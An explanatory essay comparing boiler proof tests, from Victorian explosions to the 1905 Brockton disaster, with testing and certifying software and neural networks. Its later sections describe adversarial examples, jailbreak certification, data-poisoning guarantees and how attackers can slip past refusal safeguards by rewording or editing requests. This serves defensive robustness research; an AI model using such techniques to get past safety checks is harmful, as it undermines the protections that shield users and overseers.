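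Boiler plates could thin quickly. At Sheffield, leakage and damp brickwork reduced one plate to an eighth of an inch in about a year and a half. At Dudley, mineral scale built up three inches deep inside a boiler and kept the water away from the bottom plate. The plate overheated, bulged and thinned from half an inch to about a sixteenth. The boiler exploded after six weeks' work without cleaning, so a yearly test could easily have missed the whole process.

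A cold test also leaves out the stresses that come from heat. Cool test water keeps the whole boiler at nearly one temperature, and raising the pressure does not reproduce the strains of uneven heating. Some ironworks used boilers 70 or 80 feet long, with hot gas flowing under the bottom and cool air above the top. The bottom expanded more than the top, and seams ripped. In a Cornish boiler, the fire burns in a tube that runs through the water. The tube gets hotter than the shell and lengthens more, so it pushes the ends outward. If the ends are too stiff to bulge, the tube distorts. Marten blamed this strain for deep grooves of corrosion in the plates.

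The test also misses low water, which lets plates overheat and soften. Marten thought that people blamed low water too often, and he doubted many of the causes in his own list. Still, of the 649 explosions on the list with an assigned cause, 114 fall under low water, scale or badly placed flues, and 137 under excess pressure or other carelessness, together about 39%. A cold test gives little protection against an overheated plate or a safety valve that someone has wedged shut.

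In 1870 Marten concluded that "boilers which bear the hydraulic test may still be dangerous", and that only frequent examination of every part could establish a boiler's condition. His company sold such examinations, so he had a financial interest in the conclusion, but the corroded boilers that passed the test are good evidence for it.

### Why tough metal can pass with a large crack

The reasoning behind proof tests works best for brittle metal, in which a crack that starts to grow breaks the part at once. In tough metal, a crack can tear a little and stop, and it may tear further only if the load rises. According to Chell and colleagues, parts made of very tough metal usually fail close to the load that causes plastic collapse, in which the remaining sound metal yields across its whole section. The square rule for crack sizes doesn't apply to these failures.

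In a thin, tough plate, a test at 1.5 times the working pressure can leave very little margin for a crack to grow. For example, a boiler 72 inches across with plates three eighths of an inch thick might work at 100 psi and be tested at 150. Assume it has a long lengthwise crack of even depth, and that the steel gives way when the average stress in the remaining metal reaches 55,000 psi. At 150 psi, the boiler needs 150 × 36 / 55,000, or about 0.098 inch of sound metal, so it could pass with a crack 0.277 inch deep. At 100 psi it needs about 0.065 inch, so it would break once the crack was 0.310 inch deep. The crack has to deepen by only 12%, whereas the square rule would give 125%. This estimate ignores bending and rivet holes.

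In an experiment on two steel pipes with long cracks through their walls, one pipe failed during a hydrostatic test and the other failed under repeated loading after such a test. According to *Proof-Test-Based Life Prediction of High-Toughness Pressure Vessels*, the standard theory for brittle fracture underestimated the size of the cracks that could survive a test and overestimated the life that remained after a modest overload. Both errors make a pipe seem safer than it is, although two pipes are a small sample.

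### Cracks inside the lap seam

Many nineteenth-century boilers had lap seams, in which the overlapping edges of two plates were riveted together. Some of these seams cracked on the surfaces where the plates touched, out of sight from inside or outside the boiler.

The cracks may have started during manufacture. Boilermakers curved a plate by passing it between rollers, which could not grip the last few inches, so one edge stayed nearly straight. Workers then hammered that edge down against the plate beneath it, usually while the steel was cold. According to an 1897 account in American Machinist, this could strain the steel beyond its elastic limit, especially near the line of contact or the rivet holes. The resulting cracks then deepened as the boiler flexed under changing pressure.

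A water test reveals a crack only if the crack leaks or the plate breaks. A lap-seam crack does not leak until it has gone through the plate or reached a rivet hole, and a thin remaining layer of steel can hold the test pressure. American Machinist described plate cut from a working boiler that was believed to be sound. Along much of the seam the plate had no strength left, and elsewhere only a thin layer of metal held it together.

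Inspectors also tapped boilers with hammers and judged them by the sound or feel of the blow. John Bowditch, a curator at the Henry Ford Museum, warns that hammer tests and most water tests miss lap-seam cracks. Hammer tests also missed damage to staybolts, the short rods that tie the inner and outer plates of a firebox together. Bruce Babcock, writing in Farm Collector, recounts a comparison on 13 locomotive boilers that Charles McShane published in 1899. Hammer tests found 440 broken or partly broken bolts, and drilling into the bolts then found 619 more. In one trial, three inspectors knew that someone would check their work by drilling and took all the time they wanted. They found four broken bolts but missed 46 partly broken ones. Hammer tests can miss a partly broken bolt because it still carries the blow, just as water tests can miss a partial crack because the plate still holds water.

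In November 1897 a four-year-old boiler exploded in Rochester, New York, at its usual pressure of 90 psi. The explosion killed the fireman and Patrick Shields, an inspector from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, who had arrived less than five minutes earlier to check the gauges and valves. The company's chief inspector found a hidden seam crack, and its president thought only cutting the boiler to pieces could have revealed it beforehand.

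The worst case was on March 20, 1905, when a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people and injured 117. Hartford had insured the boiler, and *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's magazine The Locomotive, sets out the inspection record.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 10, 1891 | The new boiler passes a full examination and a water test at 150 psi |
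| December 28, 1904 | An inspector examines the inside, finds no defects and declares the boiler safe |
| March 19, 1905 | The factory fires the boiler up for the first time since that inspection |
| March 20, 1905 | The boiler explodes shortly before 8 a.m. |

Investigators could rule out low water because the boiler had a plug designed to melt if the water fell too far, and they found it intact. The shell had torn along a lap seam, and The Locomotive attributed this to a crack in the outer plate where it covered the inner one. Five boiler experts told the inquest that no known test could detect such cracks. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and placed the moral blame on whoever had devised the lap-seam boiler.

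Hartford had a clear interest in showing that its inspector could not have found the crack, but two of the five experts were state inspectors, and they agreed with the insurance companies' experts. The Locomotive conceded that there was no positive evidence that the crack existed in December.

The explosion is strong evidence against relying on a visual inspection and a water test passed thirteen years earlier. It is weaker evidence against water tests in general, because The Locomotive mentions none after 1891. The boiler stood idle from the December inspection until the day before it burst. Unless the crack grew a great deal in that one day of firing, it must already have been almost deep enough in December for working pressure to break the plate. A water test well above working pressure at that inspection might have burst the boiler while it was full of cold water.

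Engineers also disagreed about the cause of these cracks. In a 2010 reply to a copy of The Locomotive's article on a railway preservation forum, Jim Templin blamed rivet holes punched through the plate. Punching hardens the surrounding metal, and Templin argued that boilers with drilled or reamed holes did not have the problem. If he was right, counting the lap seams in use would overstate the number of dangerous boilers.

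### How an overload can weaken or strengthen a boiler

A boiler can pass a proof test and have larger cracks afterwards than before. During the test a crack may tear forward, small neighbouring cracks may join, and a blunt defect in a weld may sharpen into a crack. Stress corrosion can also lengthen cracks during the test. When it does, Chell and colleagues repeat Tiffany's warning against lowering the pressure slowly, because the cracks continue to grow while the pressure is too low to break the vessel and expose them.

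The evidence on how long to hold the pressure is mixed. In one set of experiments, every failure from slow crack growth occurred within about the first minute at full load, and much longer holds made no significant difference. In other tests, growth usually slowed during a hold but sped up again if failure was close, so there may be no hold time after which a vessel is certainly safe.

An overload can also leave harmful residual stress, which is stress that remains in the metal with no load on it. Suppose a steel yields at 50 ksi in tension or compression, and the material at a notch already carries 20 ksi of compression. A test load that would add 70 ksi of compression raises the compression there only to 50 ksi, where the steel yields. When the tester removes the load, the stress moves the full 70 ksi back toward tension, leaving 20 ksi of tension that adds to any tension in service.

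The same process can help a weld. Suppose cooling has left 40 ksi of tension in it and the test would add 30. The metal yields at 50 ksi, so the stress stops rising there. When the load comes off, the stress falls by 30 ksi, leaving 20 ksi, half the original residual tension. Engineers have measured such reductions in real welds.

Overloads can also blunt the tip of a crack and leave the metal around it in compression, which slows later growth. In the pipe experiment, an overload of 2.4 times the operating pressure slowed growth enough to more than offset the tearing during the test. Some steels resist fracture better when cold if they were first loaded while warm.

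Chell and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave this last benefit out of a safety calculation, because the crack may later grow out of the metal that the overload improved. They are also wary of blunted cracks, because if fatigue sharpens the tip again, the apparent toughness may drop steeply and the part may fail without much warning. They knew of no simple way to calculate the remaining toughness of tough metals that had torn during the test.

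The test may also destroy the object. On September 19, 1969, operators at the Hinkley Point A nuclear power station in England disconnected a steam turbine from the grid for an overspeed test. The turbine normally ran at 3,000 revolutions per minute, and they planned to take it to about 3,600. At about 3,200, a disc on the rotor burst and wrecked the turbine, though nobody died or was seriously injured. Stress corrosion had cracked the disc at a keyway, a slot in its bore, and heat treatment during manufacture had left the steel brittle.

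The stress from spinning rises with the square of the speed, so the planned proof factor was (3,600 / 3,000)², or 1.44. The disc broke at about 1.14 times its normal spinning stress. The crack size needed to break a disc falls with the square of the stress. If we ignore the stress from the disc's tight fit on the shaft, this implies that the crack had already reached about 77% of the size that would have broken the disc at normal speed. The disc would probably have failed eventually without the test. The test was still a very expensive way to find a crack, because a spinning rotor, unlike cold water, stores a great deal of energy. Chell and colleagues add that violent failures can destroy the evidence of their cause.

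### Inspecting as well as testing

Marten's main remedy was to make boilers easy to examine. He wanted flues wide enough for a person to pass through, and loose bricks that an inspector could remove to see the seams. A covering of ashes or sand kept the heat in but hid leaks and corrosion, so he preferred a roof over the boiler. He described one case in which rain, leaks and the ashes themselves dangerously thinned the tops of a set of boilers in less than two years.

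Visual inspection could not solve the problem of the lap seam. One solution was to replace it with a butt joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge and riveted straps cover the join. The shell can then stay round, so the pressure bends the joint much less. Safety in Engineering describes how the Brockton explosion and another at a shoe factory in Lynn in 1906 led to strict boiler rules in Massachusetts, and then to the first ASME boiler code, dated 1914. According to Bowditch, the code bars lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old from high-pressure service. Such a limit would not have applied to the boiler at Brockton, which was 13 years old, or to the one at Rochester.

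There is a cheaper way to find cracks in staybolts. Makers drill a small hole into the outer end of each bolt, past the thickness of the plate, so that water or steam escapes through the hole if the bolt cracks there. This works only if the hole stays open. Babcock has seen locomotives in which wasps had filled every hole with mud, and reports that some of these nests may be strong enough to hold back the steam.

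Inspectors use non-destructive examination to look for defects without damaging the part. The methods include X-rays, ultrasound, and dye that seeps into surface cracks and shows where they are. Bowditch recommends X-raying old lap seams. Safety in Engineering dates gamma-ray inspection of castings and welds to the 1930s and penetrating dye to the 1940s, so the inspectors at Brockton had neither.

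Chell and colleagues recommend combining these methods with the proof test, ideally examining the part both before and after. The first examination can find cracks that the overload might extend, and the second can find damage from the test and older cracks that the overload has opened. In 1969, after repeated proof loads on engine combustor cases for the C-5 aircraft, dye showed cracks in six of the cases where inspectors could detect none before. Sensors attached to the metal can also pick up the sound of a crack growing during the test, though they cannot measure the crack's size and may respond to other noises.

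Suppose a proof test misses half of the dangerous cracks in some type of vessel and an X-ray misses a fifth. If the misses are unrelated, the two together miss a tenth. But some cracks may be hard for both to find, such as tightly closed cracks in very tough metal, and then the two together miss more than a tenth. The tester therefore needs to know which kinds of defect each method is likely to miss, as well as its average success rate.

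By about 1970 boiler explosions in the United States had fallen almost to zero, although steam pressures had risen enormously. *Safety in Engineering* attributes the decline to better design, operation, maintenance and inspection, and to a better understanding of how boilers fail. Since these changes overlapped, the decline does not show how much proof tests contributed.

### Why NASA's reviewers preferred probabilities

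A simple guarantee, such as a minimum life after the test, is safe only if each step of the calculation uses a pessimistic assumption, and Chell and colleagues found that these assumptions could use up the whole margin. Such a guarantee also accounts poorly for damage from the test, because it is based on one hypothetical crack rather than the cracks actually present.

A probabilistic analysis starts with a population of parts, such as 1,000 hypothetical vessels made of tough metal. Ten have large cracks and would fail before the next inspection, as would 4 of the 30 with medium cracks. The other 960 are sound enough to last. Without a test, 14 vessels (1.4%) would fail in service. A test breaks the 10 with large cracks, but it also extends some of the medium cracks, so that 6 more of those vessels will fail later. Of the 990 vessels that pass, 10 (about 1.0%) then fail in service. The test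 reduces the risk overall, even though it ruins 6 vessels that would otherwise have lasted. If it ruined 15, all 990 would still pass, but about 1.9% of them would fail in service.

Engineers have disagreed about whether to repeat overloads during a test. Tiffany argued that extra load cycles have no benefit and may do needless damage. Rocketdyne thought they were worthwhile for tough metals, because some parts that broke on later cycles could have failed dangerously in service. Chell and colleagues concluded that only an analysis of the whole population could show such a benefit, because each cycle removes some bad parts and slightly harms others. They thought Tiffany's position was well founded for brittle metals and corrosive environments.

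Probabilities also help an owner choose the proof factor and show which uncertainties matter most. But they require data, and a probability based on a guessed distribution of cracks could be as misleading as a poor guarantee. In 1994 there was little information about how crack sizes and toughness varied among real aerospace parts, so the reviewers proposed replacing the fixed values in the older method one at a time as better data became available.

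The reviewers thought other inspection methods could be better where they were cheaper and more effective. They had particular doubts about proof tests for very tough metals, for thin walls, and for parts whose service loads a test could not reproduce. A test may also not be worth its cost if a failure would do little harm and the part is cheap to replace. Even in these cases, a test could expose gross manufacturing errors. But where a failure in service was unacceptable and no other reliable inspection method existed, they saw no alternative to a proof test, whatever its cost and practical difficulties.

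## Whether software and neural networks allow the same inference

A boiler test supports conclusions about untested pressures because metal responds to pressure gradually and in ways engineers can calculate. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas argued that software does not respond to its inputs this way, so a passed test supports much weaker conclusions. Neural networks are also software, but their internal calculations resemble the continuous functions of traditional engineering, so it is unclear whether his argument applies to them.

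### Why Parnas distrusted tests of software

Parnas served on a panel that advised the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned defence against nuclear missiles. He resigned in June 1985 because he thought nobody could build trustworthy software for the system. He explained his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

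The first essay compares types of engineering product. Engineers describe most traditional products with continuous functions, so small changes in input cause correspondingly small changes in output, and there can be "no hidden surprises". If analysis and testing show that every component stays within its normal range, the engineer can rely on the whole product. Early digital devices could jump between states, but they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have many more states, but manufacturers build them largely from copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit exhaustively.

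A large program has too many states to test them all, and its structure has too little repetition to reduce the number of tests needed. Even a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years.

Suppose a program reads the pressure in a boiler and should open a relief valve whenever it exceeds 110 psi. The programmer mistakenly stores the reading in a space that holds only the numbers 0 to 255, so 256 is stored as 0, 257 as 1, and so on. The program opens the valve at 255 psi but leaves it shut at 256. At 400 psi it stores 144 and opens the valve again. A tester who checked only 200 and 400 psi would see two passes and miss the failure at 300, where the program stores 44. The program has no dominance, because it passes at 400 psi and fails at 300.

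Parnas called the lack of continuity a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove. Programmers could reduce the problem by dividing software into small modules and using mathematical logic, which can handle jumps. But in 1985 the logical expressions for a real program were often harder to understand than the program.

The designers of the missile defence also faced an enemy that could change its weapons and decoys on the day of battle, so Parnas thought they could not even predict the worst case with confidence. A proof factor would have meant little for such a system, because nobody knew the highest service load.

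### Borrowing a method without its assumptions

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on safety, compared software with boilers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an article from the early 1990s that appears in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Safety valves and melting plugs did not stop boiler explosions while engineers still misunderstood what caused them. Leveson thought software engineering was at a similar stage, with many new tools and little evidence about which ones worked.

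One of her examples is a method that software engineers copied from hardware. To protect against random faults, a hardware engineer can install three copies of a component and accept the majority result. If each copy fails once in a thousand uses and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. Software engineers tried the same approach by having separate teams write versions of the same program. But programs fail because of design errors, and different teams may make the same error. If all three teams misread an ambiguous instruction that matters once in a thousand uses, the majority is wrong once in a thousand uses. Several experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions fail independently, yet builders of most computerized commercial aircraft systems used the method to try to achieve extremely high reliability.

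A proof test could mislead AI developers in the same way if they copied the overload without checking that a pass means the same thing for an AI system as for a boiler.

Leveson was more hopeful than Parnas that better science would help, and she recommended keeping critical programs simple until it did. In Canada, Ontario Hydro built a nuclear plant's computerized shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of very simple code, which engineers could check mathematically as well as by testing. The system planned for the British reactor Sizewell B had about 100,000 lines, too many to check mathematically at the time.

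Aircraft provide some evidence that discontinuous software can still be dependable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that its software met the specification. This verification consisted mostly of code review, automated code analysis and testing. The accidents they attribute to software development came from wrong or missing safety requirements, as in the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

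This record counts against the strongest reading of Parnas's objection. But besides testing the software, the aircraft developers understood how it works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this understanding gave the developers most of their confidence, and that it is seldom possible for behaviour a system has learned from data. A developer can read every parameter of a neural network and still not know what the network will do with an untested input.

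### Programs that are provably continuous

The software-testing researcher Dick Hamlet argued that continuity could be a useful idea for programs too, but concluded that nobody could in practice test for it mechanically in programs with loops. Anyone who certifies software by sampling its inputs needs continuity to infer how the software behaves on the inputs between the samples, so the samples alone cannot establish continuity.

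About 25 years after Parnas's essays, Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman showed how to prove that a program is continuous by analysing its text instead of running it. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on their work in a computing magazine, adds that ordinary testing already assumes continuity. If a program computes the right square root for 10, 100 and 1,000, a tester expects it to work for the numbers in between. Programs need not behave this way, but programmers prefer functions that are easy to reason about, and these are often continuous.

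The proofs must handle branches, where a program does one thing or another depending on a condition. Suppose a program returns 2x when x is above 10, and x + 10 otherwise. A tiny change in x near 10 can switch the branch, but both formulas give 20 when x is 10, so the output does not jump. The method checks for this agreement at each branch. It then extends the argument to loops by showing that each repetition is continuous and that an extra repetition near the stopping point changes nothing. Chaudhuri and his colleagues tried their software on 13 standard algorithms and verified 11.

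They also proved that some programs have a stronger property, Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than K times that amount. In the example above, K is 2. For sorting a list of numbers, K is 1, because if no number in the list changes by more than a given amount, the value at each position in the sorted list doesn't either.

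A tester who knows K can calculate a margin. If a program with a K of 2 gives an output 5 units below a dangerous limit at a tested input, no input less than 2.5 units from the tested one can reach the limit. This is very close to the reasoning about a boiler, so Parnas's objection does not apply to all software.

It does apply to many complete systems, though, and sometimes to one output of a program but not another. For example, the shortest distance between two towns varies continuously with the lengths of the roads, but the best route can change abruptly. If one road is 50 miles long and the other is 51, a detour that adds two miles to the shorter road raises the shortest distance by only one mile but switches the recommended route to the other road. Jumps can also be correct, as when a relief valve opens at a set pressure. Continuity alone does not make a program correct, since a program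 that always reports zero pressure is continuous.

### Why a continuous network can still flip

A neural network that classifies images behaves like the route planner. Its input is a list of brightness values. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of these steps is continuous, so the network's score for each class is continuous too. The software then picks the class with the highest score, and this choice can change abruptly after a tiny change in the input.

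The jump can do harm because it also happens for unambiguous images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how an attacker can usually change a correctly classified image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network misclassifies it. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

In a simplified classifier, many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255. Suppose the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival is a weighted sum of the brightness values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker can lower each value with a positive weight by one step and raise each value with a negative weight by one step. Together these changes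 reduce the lead by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If a tester chose the direction of each step at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the lead would typically change by only about 0.015. The tester might conclude that the classifier was very stable, although the attacker could change the lead by nearly 400 times as much with steps of the same size.

Parnas's description of continuous systems combined continuity with a reasonably small K, which a tester needs to calculate a margin. Continuity alone means only that a small enough change in input has a small effect on output, with no limit on how small that change must be. For example, a score that climbs from 0 to 1 while the input moves from 5.000 to 5.001 can be continuous, but its K is at least 1,000.

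A developer can find a value of K for a neural network by calculating how much each layer can magnify a change and multiplying the results. But if each of 50 layers can at most double a change, the product is about 10¹⁵, which is too large to be a useful bound. According to Cohen and colleagues, such bounds tend to be very loose for networks capable of difficult tasks, and tighter bounds around a single input are too hard to compute for networks in general.

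Even a small K would not give dominance. A rotating shaft shakes violently near its natural frequency and runs more smoothly above it. Because the shaking changes gradually with speed, a test at one speed supports conclusions about nearby speeds. But a shaft that spins smoothly at 4,000 revolutions per minute may still shake itself apart at 3,000. A boiler has dominance because the stress intensity at every crack rises in proportion to the pressure, which is a much more specific property than continuity.

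*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a former physicist at an engineering firm, argues that good test results do not carry over to new conditions without a detailed model of the system. Engineers of critical equipment compare many measurements from a test with such a model's predictions, and a mismatch shows that there is something they have not understood. A car could work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry track and still fail in cold rain. One reader replied that very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain attacks, would still be worth having. The two positions are compatible, but a proof test is meant to support conclusions about conditions other than those of the test, so its results must carry over.

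### A provable margin for images

Randomized smoothing gives a provable margin for classifiers of almost any size. The developer builds a new classifier from the original network rather than trying to find a K for the original. The new classifier has a known limit on how strongly it responds to changes in its input.

Call the original classifier f and an image x. The software makes many copies of x and adds random noise to every brightness value in each copy. The noise comes from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The software runs f on every noisy copy, and the new classifier, g, returns the class that f chooses most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every image within a distance R of x, where

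R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. Since nobody can compute these exactly, the tester uses a safely low figure for pA and a safely high one for pB. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

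R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their brightness values. A distance of 1.16 could change 1,000 values by about 9 steps out of 255 each, or all 150,528 values by less than one step each. R, called the certified radius, covers every change within that distance, including changes made by attacks nobody has invented yet.

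The proof works by assuming the worst about f. The tester knows only that f gives the main class on 99% of noisy copies of x. An attacker wants to shift the image so that this share falls below half. The shift does most damage if all the copies that f gets wrong lie on the far side of a flat boundary, directly in the path of the shift. In that case, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from x, and shifting the image by a distance d leaves the main class with a share of

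Φ(2.326 − d/σ)

where Φ gives the fraction of the bell curve below a point. For σ = 0.5, the share is about 91% after a shift of 0.5 and 63% after a shift of 1. It reaches 50% at 1.16. Any other arrangement of errors is less harmful to g, so the guarantee holds whatever f looks like inside. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

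Like a proof test, this method applies a much heavier load than the one it certifies. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves an image of 150,528 values a distance of about 194, or 167 times the certified radius. The certified radius is so much smaller because the noise points in random directions, while an attacker can choose the most harmful one.

Further testing increases the radius slowly. Even if f gives the same class for every noisy copy, the tester can claim only that pA is very close to 1. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 1,000 unanimous copies justify a radius of about 1.23, and 100,000 justify about 1.91, so a hundred times as much testing increases the radius by roughly 55%. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. For ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, this took 110 seconds per image on the hardware of the time.

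Their results also show how much the guarantee reduced accuracy in 2019. The second column gives the share of test images for which the classifier was both correct and certified to the stated distance.

| Certified distance | Correct and certified | Correct without a guarantee | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

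The certificate applies to g, not to the original network. It guarantees that g's answer stays the same within the radius, but that answer may be wrong, and each new image needs its own certificate. An attacker does not have to stay within the radius. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels is barely visible, but it can change thousands of brightness values and move the image much farther than 1.16 from the original.

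### Why distance is harder to define for words

For small changes, the distance between images is at least a rough guide to how different they look. Written requests have no equally natural measure. One candidate is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Replacing one character turns "Do not open the valve" into "Do now open the valve", which means the opposite. "Keep the valve shut" means much the same as "Do not open the valve" but is more than ten edits away from it.

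Text is also difficult to treat mathematically, because sentences vary in length and no letter lies halfway between "w" and "t". *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the usual Lipschitz constant therefore does not apply directly to text, and uses edit distance instead.

Language models present this difficulty even though their internal calculations are continuous. The software converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, and the network's calculations on those numbers are continuous. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) found that several widely used models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, represent sentences as continuous functions over a continuous space of inputs. But a user can type only words, which are separate points in that space, and continuity does not limit how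 much the answer can change from one point to the next.

### What researchers have certified for language models

Some researchers accept edit distance and try to prove a bound for it. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) calculate how much a single edit can change the scores of a small text classifier. They divide the winning class's lead by this amount and round down to get the number of edits the result can withstand. If one edit can change the lead by at most 1 and the lead is 2.6, no two edits can change the result. On a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier was correct and certified against any single edit for 38.80% of articles, and against any two for 13.93%. These guarantees are real, but rewording a request takes far more than two edits.

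Others adapt randomized smoothing. Since adding bell-curve noise to a word makes no sense, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes random ablation, which removes parts of the user's query while keeping the developer's instructions fixed. The certified radius is measured in edits to tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes.

A simple version of ablation shows why this can work and where it stops working. Suppose a safeguard classifies many random 20-word samples from a 100-word request and refuses the request if it classifies most of them as harmful. If an attacker replaces three words, about 51% of the possible samples contain none of the replacements, so a safeguard that classified 99.9% of the original samples as harmful would still refuse. If the attacker replaces four words, only about 40% do, so the safeguard might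 still refuse but is no longer guaranteed to.

A third approach limits the kind of change instead of counting edits. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies a language model's predictions against small changes that preserve meaning, such as swapping words for synonyms. It filters out random variants whose meaning has drifted, which gives a tighter bound. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) covers random changes that preserve meaning. Such changes can shift a network's internal outputs in a consistent direction, and correcting for the shift increases the share of examples that can be certified. This is useful for ordinary variation in phrasing, but an attacker does not choose phrasings at random. The paper also leaves long answers for future research.

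An attacker may tamper with a model's training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) offers guarantees against such tampering for models that generate text, including when they call other software. These guarantees do not protect a model trained on sound data from hostile requests.

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of distance between requests with a guarantee that limits the probability of particular answers for every possible prompt. The guarantee is meant for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that should discuss only health.

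The method pairs a general language model with a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The general model proposes an answer to the user's prompt, and the system rejects it if the general model gives it a probability too many times higher than the guide model does. After a fixed number of rejections, the system declines to answer. The guide model never sees the prompt, so an attacker cannot influence its probabilities.

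Suppose the software accepts an answer only if the general model's probability averages at most 32 times the guide's per token, and it allows five attempts. An on-topic answer might have an average probability of 0.4 per token from the general model and 0.1 from the guide. The ratio is 4, so the answer passes. For a 20-token answer about tax fraud, the guide might give only 0.001 per token. If a jailbreak raises the general model's probability to 0.4, the ratio is 400 and the software rejects the answer. The answer can pass only if the general model gives it an average probability of at most 0.032 per token, so the whole answer's probability is at most 0.032²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. With five attempts, the limit is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰ for any prompt.

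That figure applies to one exact answer, but a forbidden idea can be worded in a huge number of ways. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. If 10³⁰ of them were harmful and each had a limit of 6 × 10⁻³⁰, the limits would add up to 6, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the total, and instead check the largest limit over a finite set of sample answers.

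Their system resembles a safety valve more than a proof test, because it restricts output during use. It also depends on a clear boundary between permitted and forbidden subjects. A health chatbot can give dangerous advice without leaving the subject of health, and a general-purpose assistant has no narrow subject for a guide model to confine it to.

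## Choosing what to overload in an AI system, and by how much

Edit distance is a poor measure of how different two requests are, so a tester who wants to overload a language model has to raise some other quantity. Testers have tried at least five: the number of attempts, the sampling temperature, the noise or difficulty of the input, the effort of expert attackers, and training that pushes a model toward its worst behaviour. To set a proof factor, the tester needs a unit for the chosen quantity and its highest level in service. For a pass to be useful, the test must also meet the conditions that the boiler test relies on, most importantly dominance.

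### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to load a language model is to send it the same query many times. Because answers are sampled at random, a model that refuses a harmful request nine times may comply on the tenth. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. If this probability is 0.1%, one attempt will almost certainly look safe, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one bad answer.

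The unit is one sampled answer, and the service level is the number of times people will send the query. If a developer expects people to send a query 100 times and a tester sends it 1,000 times, the proof factor is 10.

Attempts resemble pressure because a larger test contains every smaller one. If a model gives no bad answer in 1,000 attempts, it gave none in the first 100, just as a boiler on its way to 150 psi passes through 100. The owner cares about future attempts, though, and for these dominance holds only as a matter of probability. If the attempts are independent and each has elicitation probability p, the chance of getting through n of them without a bad answer is

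(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance shrinks as n grows, whatever p is. A model with an even chance of surviving 1,000 attempts has a 93% chance of surviving 100, so it has a 7% chance of failing at a tenth of the test load. For a boiler on the day of its test, that chance would be zero.

Electronics engineers use extra heat, voltage or vibration to expose weak parts quickly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts this idea to language models by sampling many answers to each prompt under fixed settings and estimating the failure rate per answer. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B with about 90 prompts in 18 risk categories. In a conventional test with three answers per prompt, average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt, every model failed sometimes, and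 each had fewer prompts with a perfect record.

Some of that drop comes from sampling more answers, since a prompt has more chances to fail in 100 answers than in three. The longer test is more useful for measuring how often each model fails, but the comparison between models depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma gave harmful answers about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS. That ratio rose to about 11 when failures to refuse also counted, and fell to 2.5 when gibberish counted too.

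Broadwater found that the estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That is enough for failure rates of several percent, like those of these models, but too few for rare failures. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.1% would produce no failures in 50 attempts 95% of the time. Broadwater also cautions that repeated answers may not be fully independent, for example because of how the servers run the model, which would make the statistics too optimistic.

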